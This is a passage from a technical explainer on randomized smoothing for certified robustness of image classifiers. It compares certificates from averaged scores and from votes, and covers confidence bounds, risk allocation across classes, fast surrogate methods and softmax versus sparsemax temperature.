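The estimates fall from 235 to 3.8 for ResNet-110 and from 22 to 4.8 for LiResNet, although the last ResNet-110 network was trained with twice as much noise as the last LiResNet. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues conclude that training with noise also reduces the variance of the classifier's output. This is plausible for a fixed amount of smoothing noise, because the limit on the variance, σ²L², falls by a factor of about 3,800 for ResNet-110 and about 21 for LiResNet.

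The conclusion is weaker if the smoothing noise matches the training noise, as it does in the paper's ImageNet experiment. The product Lσ then rises with the noise for LiResNet and shows no steady decline for ResNet-110. It is also above 1/2 in every row, so the Poincaré limit on the variance, σ²L², is above the limit of 1/4 that holds for any score. Even the LiResNet with the smallest estimated L, 4.8, would need smoothing noise below about 0.104 to bring the Poincaré limit under 1/4.

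These numbers are estimates, not upper bounds, because Delattre, Caillon and colleagues searched for steep slopes by gradient ascent within a distance of 0.15 of each image, and such a search can miss the steepest place. They say the results cannot be used directly for certification. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper bound, but for ResNet-110 it is around 10¹⁰ or more at every noise level. For LiResNet the bound is much closer to the estimate. In the network trained with the most noise, the bound is 6 and the estimate is 4.8.

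Nearly all noisy copies also lie far outside the region that the search explored. LiResNet classifies 32-by-32-pixel photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and for images of that size, noise with σ = 0.12 has a typical length of about 6.7. However, the steepest slope can greatly overstate the variance, because the Poincaré inequality uses only the average squared slope over the noisy copies. The slope of 0.04 in the linear example is much gentler than any of these estimates, and a network could have slopes of 4.8 or more in places and still have scores that vary little. One has to run the network on noisy copies to measure how much its scores vary.

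## How is a certificate computed from averaged scores, and when is it larger than one from votes?

To compare scores with votes apart from sampling error, suppose we knew both averages exactly, as if we had run the network on every possible noisy copy of the input. The certified radius would then depend only on the average score p if we average scores, or on the share of votes q if we count votes, and the variance of the outputs would not affect it.

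One theorem covers both cases. Take any function f with values between 0 and 1, and let f̂(x) be its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ around x. Salman and colleagues proved that Φ⁻¹(f̂(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. The function f can be a score or a vote, and the theorem sets no limit on how steep it is. Kaur and colleagues write the result as a pair of limits. If the average at x is p, then after a shift of length r it lies between

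Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ).

For example, if p is 0.9, a shift of length σ/2 leaves the average between 0.78 and 0.96.

Both radius formulas follow from these limits. The lower limit reaches 1/2 when r = σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which is the one-class radius. The two-class radius is the value of r at which the top two scores would meet if the top class's score fell as fast as the lower limit allows and the runner-up's rose as fast as the upper limit allows. This happens when Φ⁻¹(p₁) − r/σ = Φ⁻¹(p₂) + r/σ, so r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

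The theorem holds for every base classifier, but *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that the base network usually needs training with noise, or other robustness training, before its certificates are useful.

Averaged scores also allow a guarantee on the average score itself, which votes cannot give. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) certify this average in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, objecting that a vote cast with 51% confidence counts as much as one cast with 99%. The lower limit above implies that the average stays above a chosen level c for every shift shorter than σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(c)). With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, it stays above 0.7 for every shift shorter than about 0.38. Kumar and colleagues caution that this guarantee does not show whether the network's confidence matches its accuracy.

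### Why the theorem holds

The proof limits the slope of the average. The average f̂(x) is an integral of f, weighted by a bell curve centred on x. When x moves, the bell curve moves and f stays where it is. We can therefore differentiate the bell curve, which is smooth, instead of f, which may jump. The slope of f̂ in a direction u is

(1/σ) E[f(x + σZ) z],

where Z is a vector of standard normal noise and z is its component along u. This identity is Stein's lemma. It needs no derivative of f, so the theorem covers votes even though the Poincaré inequality does not.

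The next step is to find the largest possible slope for a given average p. Each noisy copy contributes f times z to the slope, where f cannot exceed 1 on any copy and must average p overall. The slope is largest when f is 1 wherever z exceeds a cutoff and 0 everywhere else. Any other function with the same average puts some weight on copies below the cutoff, and moving that weight to copies above it would increase the slope. The cutoff is −Φ⁻¹(p), because a standard normal variable exceeds that value with probability p.

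For this best function, the mean of f times z is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of the average is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). By the chain rule, the slope of Φ⁻¹(f̂(x)) is at most their product, 1/σ.

So an average near 0 or 1 can change only slowly. With σ = 0.5, the average can change by at most 0.80 per unit of distance when it is 0.5, 0.35 when it is 0.9 and 0.05 when it is 0.99. This is why the radius grows without limit as p approaches 1.

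A single limit on the slope for all values of p gives a weaker certificate. Salman and colleagues also proved such a limit, about 0.80/σ. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues later halved it to 0.40/σ and credited the improvement to an extra assumption, that the base function is Lipschitz. The assumption seems unnecessary, because the slope in the proof above is at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, and φ never exceeds 0.40. Even with the halved limit, the radius cannot exceed 1.25σ, however high the average.

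Kumar and colleagues reach the same result with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem about statistical tests, which Cohen and colleagues had used for votes. The lemma uses the ratio of each noisy copy's likelihoods before and after the shift. For Gaussian noise, this ratio depends only on the component of the noise along the shift, so the worst function again changes value at a plane perpendicular to the shift.

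### The worst case is itself a vote

The function that maximizes the slope is a hard threshold, equal to 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. A certificate based only on the average score must hold for such a function, so an average score of p gives the same radius as a vote share of p, even when the actual score varies gradually. As with votes, no larger radius is valid if only the average is known, because the hard threshold's average falls to 1/2 after a shift of σΦ⁻¹(p).

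This caution can make the certified radius much smaller than it could be. For example, the roughly normal score from the previous section has mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.02. Its average certifies a radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.55), or 0.126σ. The class wins 99.4% of the votes, which certify a radius of 2.5σ, the true distance to the boundary. With σ = 0.5, the two radii are 0.063 and 1.25 in units of the input.

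The average score in this example falls by 0.04 per unit of distance, but a function with average 0.55 could fall by up to 0.79 per unit, about 20 times as fast. The certificate has to hold for the faster fall, so its radius is about 20 times too small. Votes avoid this loss because cutting a linear score at 1/2 gives a function that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. This function is the worst case for votes, so their certificate is exact.

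Both smoothed classifiers change their answer at the same distance, 1.25, so the smaller provable radius doesn't mean that averaging made the classifier less robust.

When scores are normally distributed, votes generally give the larger certificate. For a small margin m and a standard deviation s, averaging certifies a radius of about 2.5mσ, and votes certify mσ/s. Averaging would certify more only if s were above about 0.4, and a normal distribution that wide would not fit between 0 and 1.

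Kumar and colleagues give a more extreme example, a "flat" classifier that gives the top class a score of 0.55 on every noisy copy. Gaussian noise can reach any point, so the score must be 0.55 practically everywhere, and no shift can change the answer. The average score still certifies a radius of only 0.126σ. They use the example to argue for certificates based on the whole distribution of scores, which would give an unlimited radius. Unlike the average, the vote share measures how much of the distribution lies above the threshold. Here the class wins every vote, so counting votes also gives an unlimited radius.

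### When averaging gives the larger radius

With two classes and the one-class formula, averaging gives the larger radius exactly when the mean score p exceeds the vote share q. Call a noisy copy "won" if the class scores above 1/2 on it and "lost" otherwise. Replacing votes with scores has two effects. On each lost copy, the class gains its score X, where the vote gave it 0. On each won copy, it loses its doubt, 1 − X, because the vote gave it a full 1. Hence

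p − q = E[X on lost copies] − E[1 − X on won copies],

where each term counts as zero on all other copies. Averaging wins if the support that the class keeps on lost copies is greater than the doubt on won copies.

Suppose the class scores 0.95 on the 60% of copies it wins and 0.40 on the rest, which it loses. Its vote share is 0.60. Averaging the scores adds 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 from the copies it loses and subtracts 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 because it scores below 1 on the copies it wins, so the average score is 0.60 + 0.16 − 0.03 = 0.73. The certified radius is 0.25σ with votes and 0.61σ with averaged scores. The variance across copies is 0.24 for votes and 0.073 for scores.

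The next table keeps the same two scores and changes how often each occurs.

| Share of copies scoring 0.95 | Average score | Radius from votes | Radius from averaging | Variance of the vote | Variance of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.25σ | 0.61σ | 0.24 | 0.073 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.84σ | 0.99σ | 0.16 | 0.048 |
| 90% | 0.895 | 1.28σ | 1.25σ | 0.09 | 0.027 |
| 99% | 0.9445 | 2.33σ | 1.59σ | 0.0099 | 0.0030 |
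| 100% | 0.95 | unlimited | 1.64σ | 0 | 0 |

Averaging gives a larger radius than voting until the class gets about 89% of the votes. Beyond that, the class loses too few copies for its scores on them to make up for the 5% it falls short on each copy it wins. A lower variance does not imply a larger exact radius. In the first four rows, averaging cuts the variance by the same factor, about 3.3, but it increases the radius in two rows and reduces it in the other two.

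The possible gain is also limited, because a lost copy scores at most 1/2, so averaging can move the mean at most halfway from q to 1. A vote share of 0.60 can become an average of at most 0.80, which raises the radius from 0.25σ to 0.84σ. A share of 0.99 can become at most 0.995, which raises the radius only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ. For any gain at that share, the won copies must score above 0.995 on average if the lost ones score close to 1/2, and higher still if the lost ones score lower.

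The possible loss is much larger, because if a class scores barely above 1/2 on the copies it wins and 0 on the rest, its average is only about half its vote share. A class with 99% of the votes could then have an average below 1/2 and get no one-class certificate. Averaging therefore helps most when the votes are divided and the network is much more confident on the copies it assigns to the winning class than on the others, and it does most harm when the votes are nearly unanimous but the scores are modest.

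Both patterns may be common in real networks. Kumar and colleagues plotted softmax scores against vote-based radii for networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained, with σ = 0.25, and found very little correlation. Many ImageNet images had low scores and large radii, possibly because softmax scores must sum to 1 across a thousand classes. Averaging the softmax scores would probably shrink the certificates for these images. Some CIFAR-10 images had high scores and small radii, which leaves more room for averaging to help.

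### Many classes

With more than two classes, a class can win a noisy copy with a score well below 1/2, so the doubt on won copies can be much greater. Suppose a class scores 0.3 on every copy and 700 rivals score 0.001 each. The class wins every vote, so its vote-based radius is unlimited. Its average of 0.3 gives no one-class certificate. The two-class formula gives

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.3) − Φ⁻¹(0.001)) = 1.28σ.

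The runner-up's average matters more with averaged softmax scores than with votes. Softmax gives every class a nonzero score, however unlikely the class, and the one-class formula counts all the other classes' scores against the top class, whereas under voting a class that never wins adds nothing to that total.

Comparing p and q also no longer determines which method gives the larger two-class radius. One has to compute both radii in full, because they depend on the runner-up too, and averaging may raise or lower its mean.

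### Two different classifiers

Averaging scores and counting votes define two different smoothed classifiers, which can disagree about the label. Suppose a network chooses between cat and fox, and it scores cat at 0.95 on 40% of the noisy copies and at 0.40 on the other 60%. The average score for cat is 0.62, so averaging returns cat, with a radius of 0.31σ. Fox gets 60% of the votes, so voting returns fox, with a radius of 0.25σ. Both certificates are valid because each guarantees only that its own classifier's answer will not change within its radius.

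With three classes, averaging can return a class that wins no votes. Suppose cat always scores 0.40. On half the copies, fox scores 0.50 and truck 0.10, and on the other half these two scores are reversed. Cat never has the highest score, but its average is 0.40, while fox and truck average 0.30 each. Averaging therefore returns cat with a two-class radius of 0.14σ. Voting has no winner to certify because fox and truck split the votes evenly.

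When averaging and voting give different answers, neither is right by definition. Averaging lets a few copies that the network classifies with high confidence outweigh a majority that it classifies with low confidence, which improves accuracy only if the network's confidence is a good guide to the correct class. In practice, the two classifiers seem to behave alike much of the time. Salman and colleagues searched for adversarial examples against the averaged classifier and found that these also worked well against the voting classifier.

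Averaging scores instead of counting votes can move the decision boundary as well as increase the provable radius. In the earlier example, the class scores 0.95 on 60% of copies and 0.40 on the rest. If a plane separates the two regions and the input moves directly away from the high-scoring side, the votes split evenly after a shift of 0.25σ, but the average score does not fall to 1/2 until the shift reaches 1.16σ.

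This rules out computing both certificates for each input and reporting the answer with the larger radius. In the cat-and-fox example, with a plane between the two regions, that procedure returns cat with a radius of 0.31σ at the original input. If the input moves away from the side that favours cat, the average for cat falls and the vote share for fox rises. After a shift of about 0.034σ, fox has the larger radius and the procedure returns fox, so the answer changes at about a ninth of the distance that the certificate was supposed to cover.

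The same problem affects the procedure that Delattre, Araujo and colleagues propose. For each input, it tries several simplex maps, including the hardmax, at several temperatures, and keeps the combination with the largest estimated radius. Their theorem guarantees the answer of a classifier that uses that same combination on every input, but the procedure could choose a different combination for an altered input and give a different answer. Choosing one map and one temperature in advance for all inputs would restore the guarantee.

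Delattre, Caillon and colleagues also apply the same radius formulas to averaged scores and votes. Their experiments test new confidence intervals and a certificate that uses the Lipschitz constant, but they do not compare averaged scores with votes on the same network with everything else held fixed. Such a comparison would show how often real scores meet the condition under which averaged scores give the larger certificate.

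## How does output variance affect a certificate estimated from samples?

The true average is unknown in practice, so a certificate has to rely on a confidence bound from n noisy copies. The standard error of the estimated average is the outputs' standard deviation divided by √n. For a score centred on the threshold with a standard deviation of 0.02, thresholding multiplies the variance by 625, so estimating the average to the same precision takes 625 times as many votes as scores.

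A certificate needs different precision from averages of thresholded and unthresholded scores, because it first has to establish which side of 1/2 the average lies on, and thresholding moves the average further from 1/2.

### The margin grows almost as much as the noise

Take a normal score with mean 1/2 + m and standard deviation s, where m is small compared with s. Its signal-to-noise ratio, the margin divided by the standard deviation, is m/s. The class wins a share Φ(m/s) of the votes. Since Φ has slope 1/√(2π) at zero, this share is about 1/2 + m/(s√(2π)). Near the threshold a vote's standard deviation is about 1/2, so the signal-to-noise ratio of the votes is

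2 × m/(s√(2π)) = √(2/π) × m/s ≈ 0.80 m/s.

The number of copies needed to find the right side grows with the inverse square of this ratio, so averaging votes takes π/2 (about 1.57) times as many copies as averaging scores.

Consider scores with a standard deviation s of 0.02 and a mean that exceeds 1/2 by a margin m of 0.002. Thresholding raises the margin 20-fold, to 0.040, and the standard deviation 25-fold, to 0.5. A risk of 0.001 corresponds to an average 3.09 standard errors above 1/2, which takes about 955 scores or 1,500 votes to reach. If m and s were both 100 times smaller, thresholding would raise the variance six-million-fold, but using votes instead of scores would still take only 1.57 times as many copies.

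The factor depends on the shape of the score's distribution. Statisticians know this as the comparison between the sign test and a test based on the mean. If the distribution is symmetric, with standard deviation s and density g at its centre, the votes' signal-to-noise ratio is 2gs times that of the scores. Heavy tails raise s without lowering g much, which improves the votes' ratio relative to that of the scores.

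| Distribution of the score | Votes' signal-to-noise ratio relative to scores | Votes needed per score |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.58 | 3 |
| Normal | 0.80 | 1.57 |
| 90% normal with standard deviation 0.02, 10% with 0.1 | 1.35 | 0.55 |
| Double exponential | 1.41 | 0.5 |

In the third row, a tenth of the copies are erratic. These copies more than triple the variance of the score, but each still counts as only one vote.

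As the margin grows, the ratio of margin to standard deviation increases faster for votes than for scores. For a normally distributed score, the two ratios are equal when the mean is about 1.2 standard deviations from the threshold. At two standard deviations, the ratio is 3.2 for votes and 2 for scores.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues recognise that the hardmax gives the largest margins. They describe the choice of simplex map as a trade-off between margin and variance, but they consider only the variance in their example at one half.

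### Three bounds on an average

These ratios describe ideal estimates, but a certificate needs a lower bound that is wrong with probability at most α for every distribution the outputs might have. The three bounds below require independent samples and a sample size fixed in advance.

**Clopper–Pearson** applies only to votes. If a class wins k of n votes, the lower bound on its true share is the share at which it would win k or more votes with probability α. If it wins all n votes, the bound is α^(1/n). The method needs no separate variance estimate, because a vote's mean determines its variance.

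For any outputs between 0 and 1, **Hoeffding's inequality** gives a lower bound on the true average by subtracting √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) from the observed average. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out that this amount reflects the worst-case variance of 1/4, however little the outputs vary. Lecuyer and colleagues used Hoeffding's bound for averaged scores.

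**Empirical Bernstein** also applies to any outputs between 0 and 1, but it uses their sample variance V. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a version that subtracts

√(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues use this version for their averaged scores.

The next table shows how much each bound subtracts from the average with n = 10,000 and α = 0.001.

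| Sample | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, 50% for the class | 0.0186 | 0.0213 | 0.0155 |
| Votes, 90% for the class | 0.0186 | 0.0135 | 0.0096 |
| Scores with variance 0.0004 | 0.0186 | 0.0026 | – |
| All outputs equal to 1 | 0.0186 | 0.0018 | 0.0007 |

Empirical Bernstein gives a tighter bound than Hoeffding when the sample variance is below about 0.19. This cutoff rises to 0.21 with 100,000 copies and falls to 0.11 with 1,000 and 0.0003 with 100. For votes, Clopper–Pearson gives the tightest bound of the three in every row.

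The high variance of votes near the threshold reduces the certified radius very little. With 100,000 copies, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound exceeds 1/2 once the class wins about 50.5% of the votes. A class with a smaller true share usually gets no certificate, but its exact radius would have been less than about 0.012σ. With 10,000 copies, this limit is 0.039σ.

Sampling reduces the certified radius most when the votes do not vary at all. If a class wins every possible vote, its exact radius is unlimited, but 100,000 unanimous votes certify only 3.8σ. The radius depends on Φ⁻¹, which is so steep near 1 that a tiny reduction in the average greatly reduces the radius.

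### Where the additive term comes from

Suppose every output in the sample equals 1, whether the outputs are scores or votes. With 10,000 copies, Clopper–Pearson certifies 3.2σ and empirical Bernstein certifies 2.9σ. With 100,000 copies, they certify 3.8σ and 3.6σ. The sample variance is zero, so the gap between the two methods comes entirely from the second term of the empirical Bernstein formula.

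The proof by Maurer and Pontil shows where this term comes from. They start from Bennett's inequality, which uses the true variance v and subtracts √(2v ln(1/α)/n) + ln(1/α)/(3n). They then show that the true standard deviation exceeds the sample's by more than √(2 ln(1/α)/(n − 1)) with probability at most α. Allowing each statement a failure probability of α/2 changes ln(1/α) to ln(2/α). Adding the allowance for the standard deviation to Bennett's first term contributes about 2 ln(2/α)/n, and Bennett's second term contributes another ln(2/α)/(3n). The coefficients 2 and 1/3 add up to the 7/3 in the formula, so about six-sevenths of the additive term comes from not knowing the variance.

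Any valid lower bound computed from the sample alone must subtract something from the sample mean, even when every sampled output is 1. An output that equals 0 on 0.069% of noisy copies and 1 on the rest gives 10,000 ones in a row with probability 0.001, so the bound cannot rule it out. Clopper–Pearson subtracts exactly this 0.069%, and empirical Bernstein subtracts about 2.6 times as much.

The additive term also cancels the scores' advantage near the threshold. In the example with m = 0.002 and s = 0.02, votes with Clopper–Pearson need about 1,500 copies for a typical sample to put the lower bound above 1/2, while scores with empirical Bernstein need about 13,400. Even without the additive term, the scores would need 1,520, because the bound would still subtract √(2 ln(2/α)) = 3.90 standard errors from the mean, compared with 3.09 in the ideal calculation.

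A better bound could close most of this gap but not all of it. Suppose one score averages 0.502 and a second is identical except that it drops to 0 on 0.4% of copies. The second score averages 0.5, so a valid procedure may certify it with probability at most 0.001. A sample of n copies contains no such drop with probability 0.996ⁿ, and the two scores then look the same. Any valid procedure therefore needs about 1,560 copies to certify the first score at least half the time, however small that score's variance is. This minimum does not apply to votes. If s were 0.002 instead of 0.02, the class would win 84% of the votes, and about 20 would be enough.

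Averaging does need fewer copies when the scores are spread widely and evenly. For a score uniform between 0.06 and 0.96, with mean 0.51, empirical Bernstein needs about 13,600 copies and Clopper–Pearson on the votes needs about 19,300. The score's variance is 0.0675, far higher than in the example where averaging needs more copies. Low variance is therefore a poor guide to whether averaging saves samples. The saving depends on the margin relative to the spread, the shape of the distribution, and whether n is large enough to make the additive term small compared with the margin.

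### Bounds from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed a tighter bound on the mean of outputs between 0 and 1. Their method tests whether the true mean could be as low as a candidate value μ by tracking the wealth of an imaginary gambler, who starts with one unit of money and bets that the outputs will be higher than μ. Before each output X, the gambler chooses a stake λ between 0 and 1/μ, and X then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(X − μ).

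If the true mean is μ or less, the gambler cannot expect to gain. Ville's inequality then implies that wealth starting at 1 has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. We can therefore reject μ as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, and the lower bound is the smallest candidate not rejected.

If every output equals 1 and the gambler always stakes the maximum, the wealth grows by a factor of 1/μ each time. The lower bound is then α^(1/n), the same as Clopper–Pearson's. But a single output of 0 would leave the gambler with nothing, so practical strategies stake less and adjust to the outputs seen so far. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) describes Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's two constructions: a form of empirical Bernstein that updates its settings after each output, and the betting game itself.

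In the example with margin 0.002 and standard deviation 0.02, a gambler who staked the maximum against μ = 1/2 would need about 2,200 scores. This is a sixth of what empirical Bernstein needs and not far above the floor of 1,560, but still more than the 1,500 votes. Betting is the natural choice for certificates from averaged scores because it requires no stronger assumptions than Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein.

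### Dividing the risk among classes

The one-class radius needs only a bound on the top class's average, so that bound can use the whole risk α. The two-class radius also needs an upper bound on the runner-up's average, and nobody knows in advance which class is the true runner-up.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which allows the interval for each of the c classes a risk of α/c of being wrong. The probability that any interval is wrong is then at most α, even though the classes' results depend on one another. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a total risk of 0.001 means a risk of one in a million for each class.

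To avoid such a small share, they propose a class-partitioning method:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies, and give the top class and the runner-up a bucket each. Put all remaining classes into a third bucket.
2. While the third bucket holds more votes than the runner-up, move its largest class into a bucket of its own.
3. Classify a fresh batch, 10,000 copies in their experiments. Compute a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other bucket, each with risk α divided by the number of buckets.
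4. Compute the radius from the lower bound and the largest of the upper bounds.

Merging classes is safe because a bucket's share is at least as large as that of any class in it. On ImageNet, the method usually ended with three to five buckets. Its certified accuracy was close to that of the one-class radius when the noise was weak and close to that of the full Bonferroni correction when the noise was strong. At noise levels in between, its certified accuracy was higher than both.

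*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) divides the risk into only two parts, one for the top class and one for the rival with the most votes in the sample. Even if that rival is not the true runner-up, it has at least as many votes, so its upper bound is at least as high as the true runner-up's. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this two-class procedure gave an average radius of 0.61, compared with 0.50 for the one-class procedure.

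Delattre, Caillon and colleagues argue that this allocation is flawed because intervals with risk α/2 do not hold for all classes at once. They give a multinomial distribution as a counterexample.

The certificate does not need all the rivals' upper bounds to hold at once, though. The true runner-up is one fixed class, and its upper bound is too low with probability at most α/2. Whenever that bound holds, the largest upper bound among the rivals is also high enough. Voráček's argument is therefore correct if a separate batch has already picked the top class, as in the procedure of Cohen and colleagues. If the same batch picks the top class and measures its share, that share may be inflated by chance, and this short proof no longer applies.

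The class-partitioning method picks its top class from a separate batch, so it too could give α/2 to the top class and α/2 to the rivals, without any buckets. The resulting radius would never be smaller.

The same argument works for averaged scores, except that we should compute an upper bound with risk α/2 for every rival and use the largest. The rival with the largest average may not have the largest empirical Bernstein bound, because the bound also depends on the variance.

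The choice of allocation has only a modest effect on the radius. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 3.20σ for the one-class procedure, 3.17σ with two shares of risk, 3.15σ with four buckets and 2.99σ with 1,000 shares. If the top class wins 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the exact radius is 0.36σ, compared with 0.31σ for two shares and 0.29σ for 1,000 shares.

### Smaller samples with the same guarantee

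Voráček also improves the Clopper–Pearson bound. A count of n votes has only n + 1 possible values, so the bound does too, and for most true shares it is wrong with probability below α. If the true share is above α^(1/n), the bound is never wrong.

To remove this slack, Voráček draws a random number W between 0 and 1 and counts only a fraction W of the probability of getting exactly k votes. This bound is wrong with probability exactly α, and Voráček proves that no other bound with the same error probability rules out false values more often. The gain is largest when the votes are nearly unanimous.

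With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius rises from 3.20σ to 3.23σ if W is 0.5 and to 3.50σ if W is 0.01. If W is below 0.001, the radius is unlimited. Two people who certify the same image from the same votes can therefore report different radii because of a draw unrelated to the image. Drawing W repeatedly and keeping the largest radius invalidates the guarantee.

The larger reduction in copies comes from stopping early. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only if it is computed once, after a number of copies chosen in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every copy, and the probability that any of these intervals is wrong is at most α, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

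Voráček builds such sequences for votes in two ways. The first recomputes the interval only when the sample size reaches a power of two, and gives the k-th interval a risk of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the risks add up to α. The second is a betting game in which a gambler divides the money between "yes" and "no" according to the votes so far.

In experiments testing whether CIFAR-10 images had at least a given radius, Voráček modified the first kind of sequence. He recomputed its interval each time the sample grew by about 10%, rather than each time it doubled, and adjusted the division of the risk. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues checks after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies.

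| Radius to certify | Horváth and colleagues | Recomputed intervals | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

These averages are well below the usual 100,000 copies because most images are far from the cutoff, but they depend heavily on the network. When Voráček retrained the network with the same method, the betting sequence needed 2,206 copies at radius 0.5, about four times as many as before.

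Early stopping also saves less when the goal is a precise estimate instead of a yes-or-no answer. Narrowing the interval for the vote share to a width of 0.01 took almost 200,000 copies on average.

### Replacing the noisy copies

Two methods from 2026 go further and remove most or all of the noisy network runs at certification time. Both weaken the guarantee.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* runs the network once on the clean image. It approximates the network's features as linear around that image to calculate how Gaussian noise would spread the logits. It then replaces the resulting distribution of scores with a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. The method draws 100,000 lists from this distribution, which takes little compute, then counts how often the top class has the largest entry and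 applies Clopper–Pearson to the count. With σ = 0.5, this reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet.

The confidence bound covers only the error from drawing a finite number of lists, not the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's actual behaviour under noise. A theorem in the paper limits this difference when the logits vary little, but the limit contains an unspecified constant and is not used to calculate the radius. The linear approximation also assumes small noise, while noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image.

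The paper's results suggest that the error can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing certified the correct class on 8.4% of test images, while the Laplace-bridged method certified it on 85.4%. Ordinary smoothing used 100,000 real noisy copies, so it misses very few images where the correct class truly wins a majority of the votes. If both methods used the same network and images, the new method's lower bound was therefore wrong for roughly 77% of the images, although its nominal risk was 0.1%. The higher figure is better evidence that the approximation fails for this network than of the stronger robustness the paper claims.

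Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict from the clean image what share of the votes each class would win. To correct its errors, they run the ordinary procedure on a separate set of calibration images and subtract the resulting lower bound for each image from the surrogate's prediction. They then choose an offset at least as large as most of these differences. The certificate for a new image uses the surrogate's prediction minus this offset, so computing it takes one network run instead of 10,000.

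This guarantee is proven, but it holds on average over new images that resemble the calibration images, not for each image separately. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a change in the kind of images can break it. Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem, because an attacker can search for inputs on which the surrogate is overconfident. Ordinary smoothing's guarantee holds for any input, including one chosen by an attacker.

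The main experiments also allowed a total risk of 0.25 instead of the usual 0.001, so in a batch of 10,000 images, up to 2,500 lower bounds could be wrong on average, rather than ten. With both methods held to a risk of 0.25, the surrogate's share of correctly certified images was within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing's on all four datasets.

A lower risk requires a larger offset, which limits the radius for every image. With an offset of 0.05, no radius could exceed 1.64σ. Matching the 3.2σ radius available from 10,000 unanimous votes would require an offset below 0.0007. Preparing the training data also takes computation, so the surrogate uses less computation overall than ordinary smoothing with 10,000 copies only after about 50,000 to 100,000 certificates. Against methods that adapt the number of copies to each image, it uses less only after about 180,000 to 210,000 certificates.

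## How soft should the scores be?

Votes and softmax scores are two points on a continuous range of softness, which the temperature of the simplex map controls. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues describe a trade-off between margin and variance, in which a harder map raises the radius by putting the top class further ahead of its rivals, while a softer map is meant to reduce the allowance for sampling error.

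### Three maps on the same logits

Suppose the logits for three classes are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.

| Map | Scores | Lead over the runner-up | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 | 0.16 | 1/2 |
| Sparsemax | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Hardmax | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | none |

Sparsemax, which André Martins and Ramón Astudillo introduced in 2016, returns the list of scores closest to the logits in Euclidean distance. To compute it, one does the following:

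1. Sort the logits from largest to smallest, z₁ ≥ z₂ ≥ … ≥ z_c.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k·z_k is greater than z₁ + … + z_k. The top k classes will have positive scores.
3. Compute ρ = (z₁ + … + z_k − 1)/k.
4. Subtract ρ from every logit and replace any negative result with 0.

In the example, k = 2 passes the test because 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2 is greater than 1.6, and k = 3 fails because 1 is less than 1.6. So ρ is (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3, and the scores are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The two nonzero scores are their logits minus ρ, so they keep the 0.4 gap between the logits, which softmax shrinks to 0.16.

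Sparsemax maps the logits to the nearest point in the probability simplex, which is a convex set. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them, so sparsemax has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and the total variance of its outputs is at most that of the logits.

The difference between softmax and sparsemax grows with the number of classes. If one class has a logit of 5 and 999 other classes have logits of 0, softmax gives the top class only 0.13, because the small scores of the other classes add up to 0.87. Sparsemax gives the top class 1, as it does whenever the top logit exceeds every other logit by at least 1.

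### Temperature

Dividing the logits by a temperature t before applying the map makes the scores harder if t is below 1 and softer if t is above 1.

| Temperature | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.41, 0.34, 0.25 | 0.57, 0.37, 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 | 0.70, 0.30, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 | 0.90, 0.10, 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 1, 0, 0 |

Softmax and sparsemax both approach the hardmax as the temperature t falls. Sparsemax equals the hardmax when t is no larger than the top logit's lead over the next largest, here 0.4, while softmax always gives the other classes some probability. But lowering the temperature also makes both maps steeper, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/(2t) for softmax and 1/t for sparsemax.

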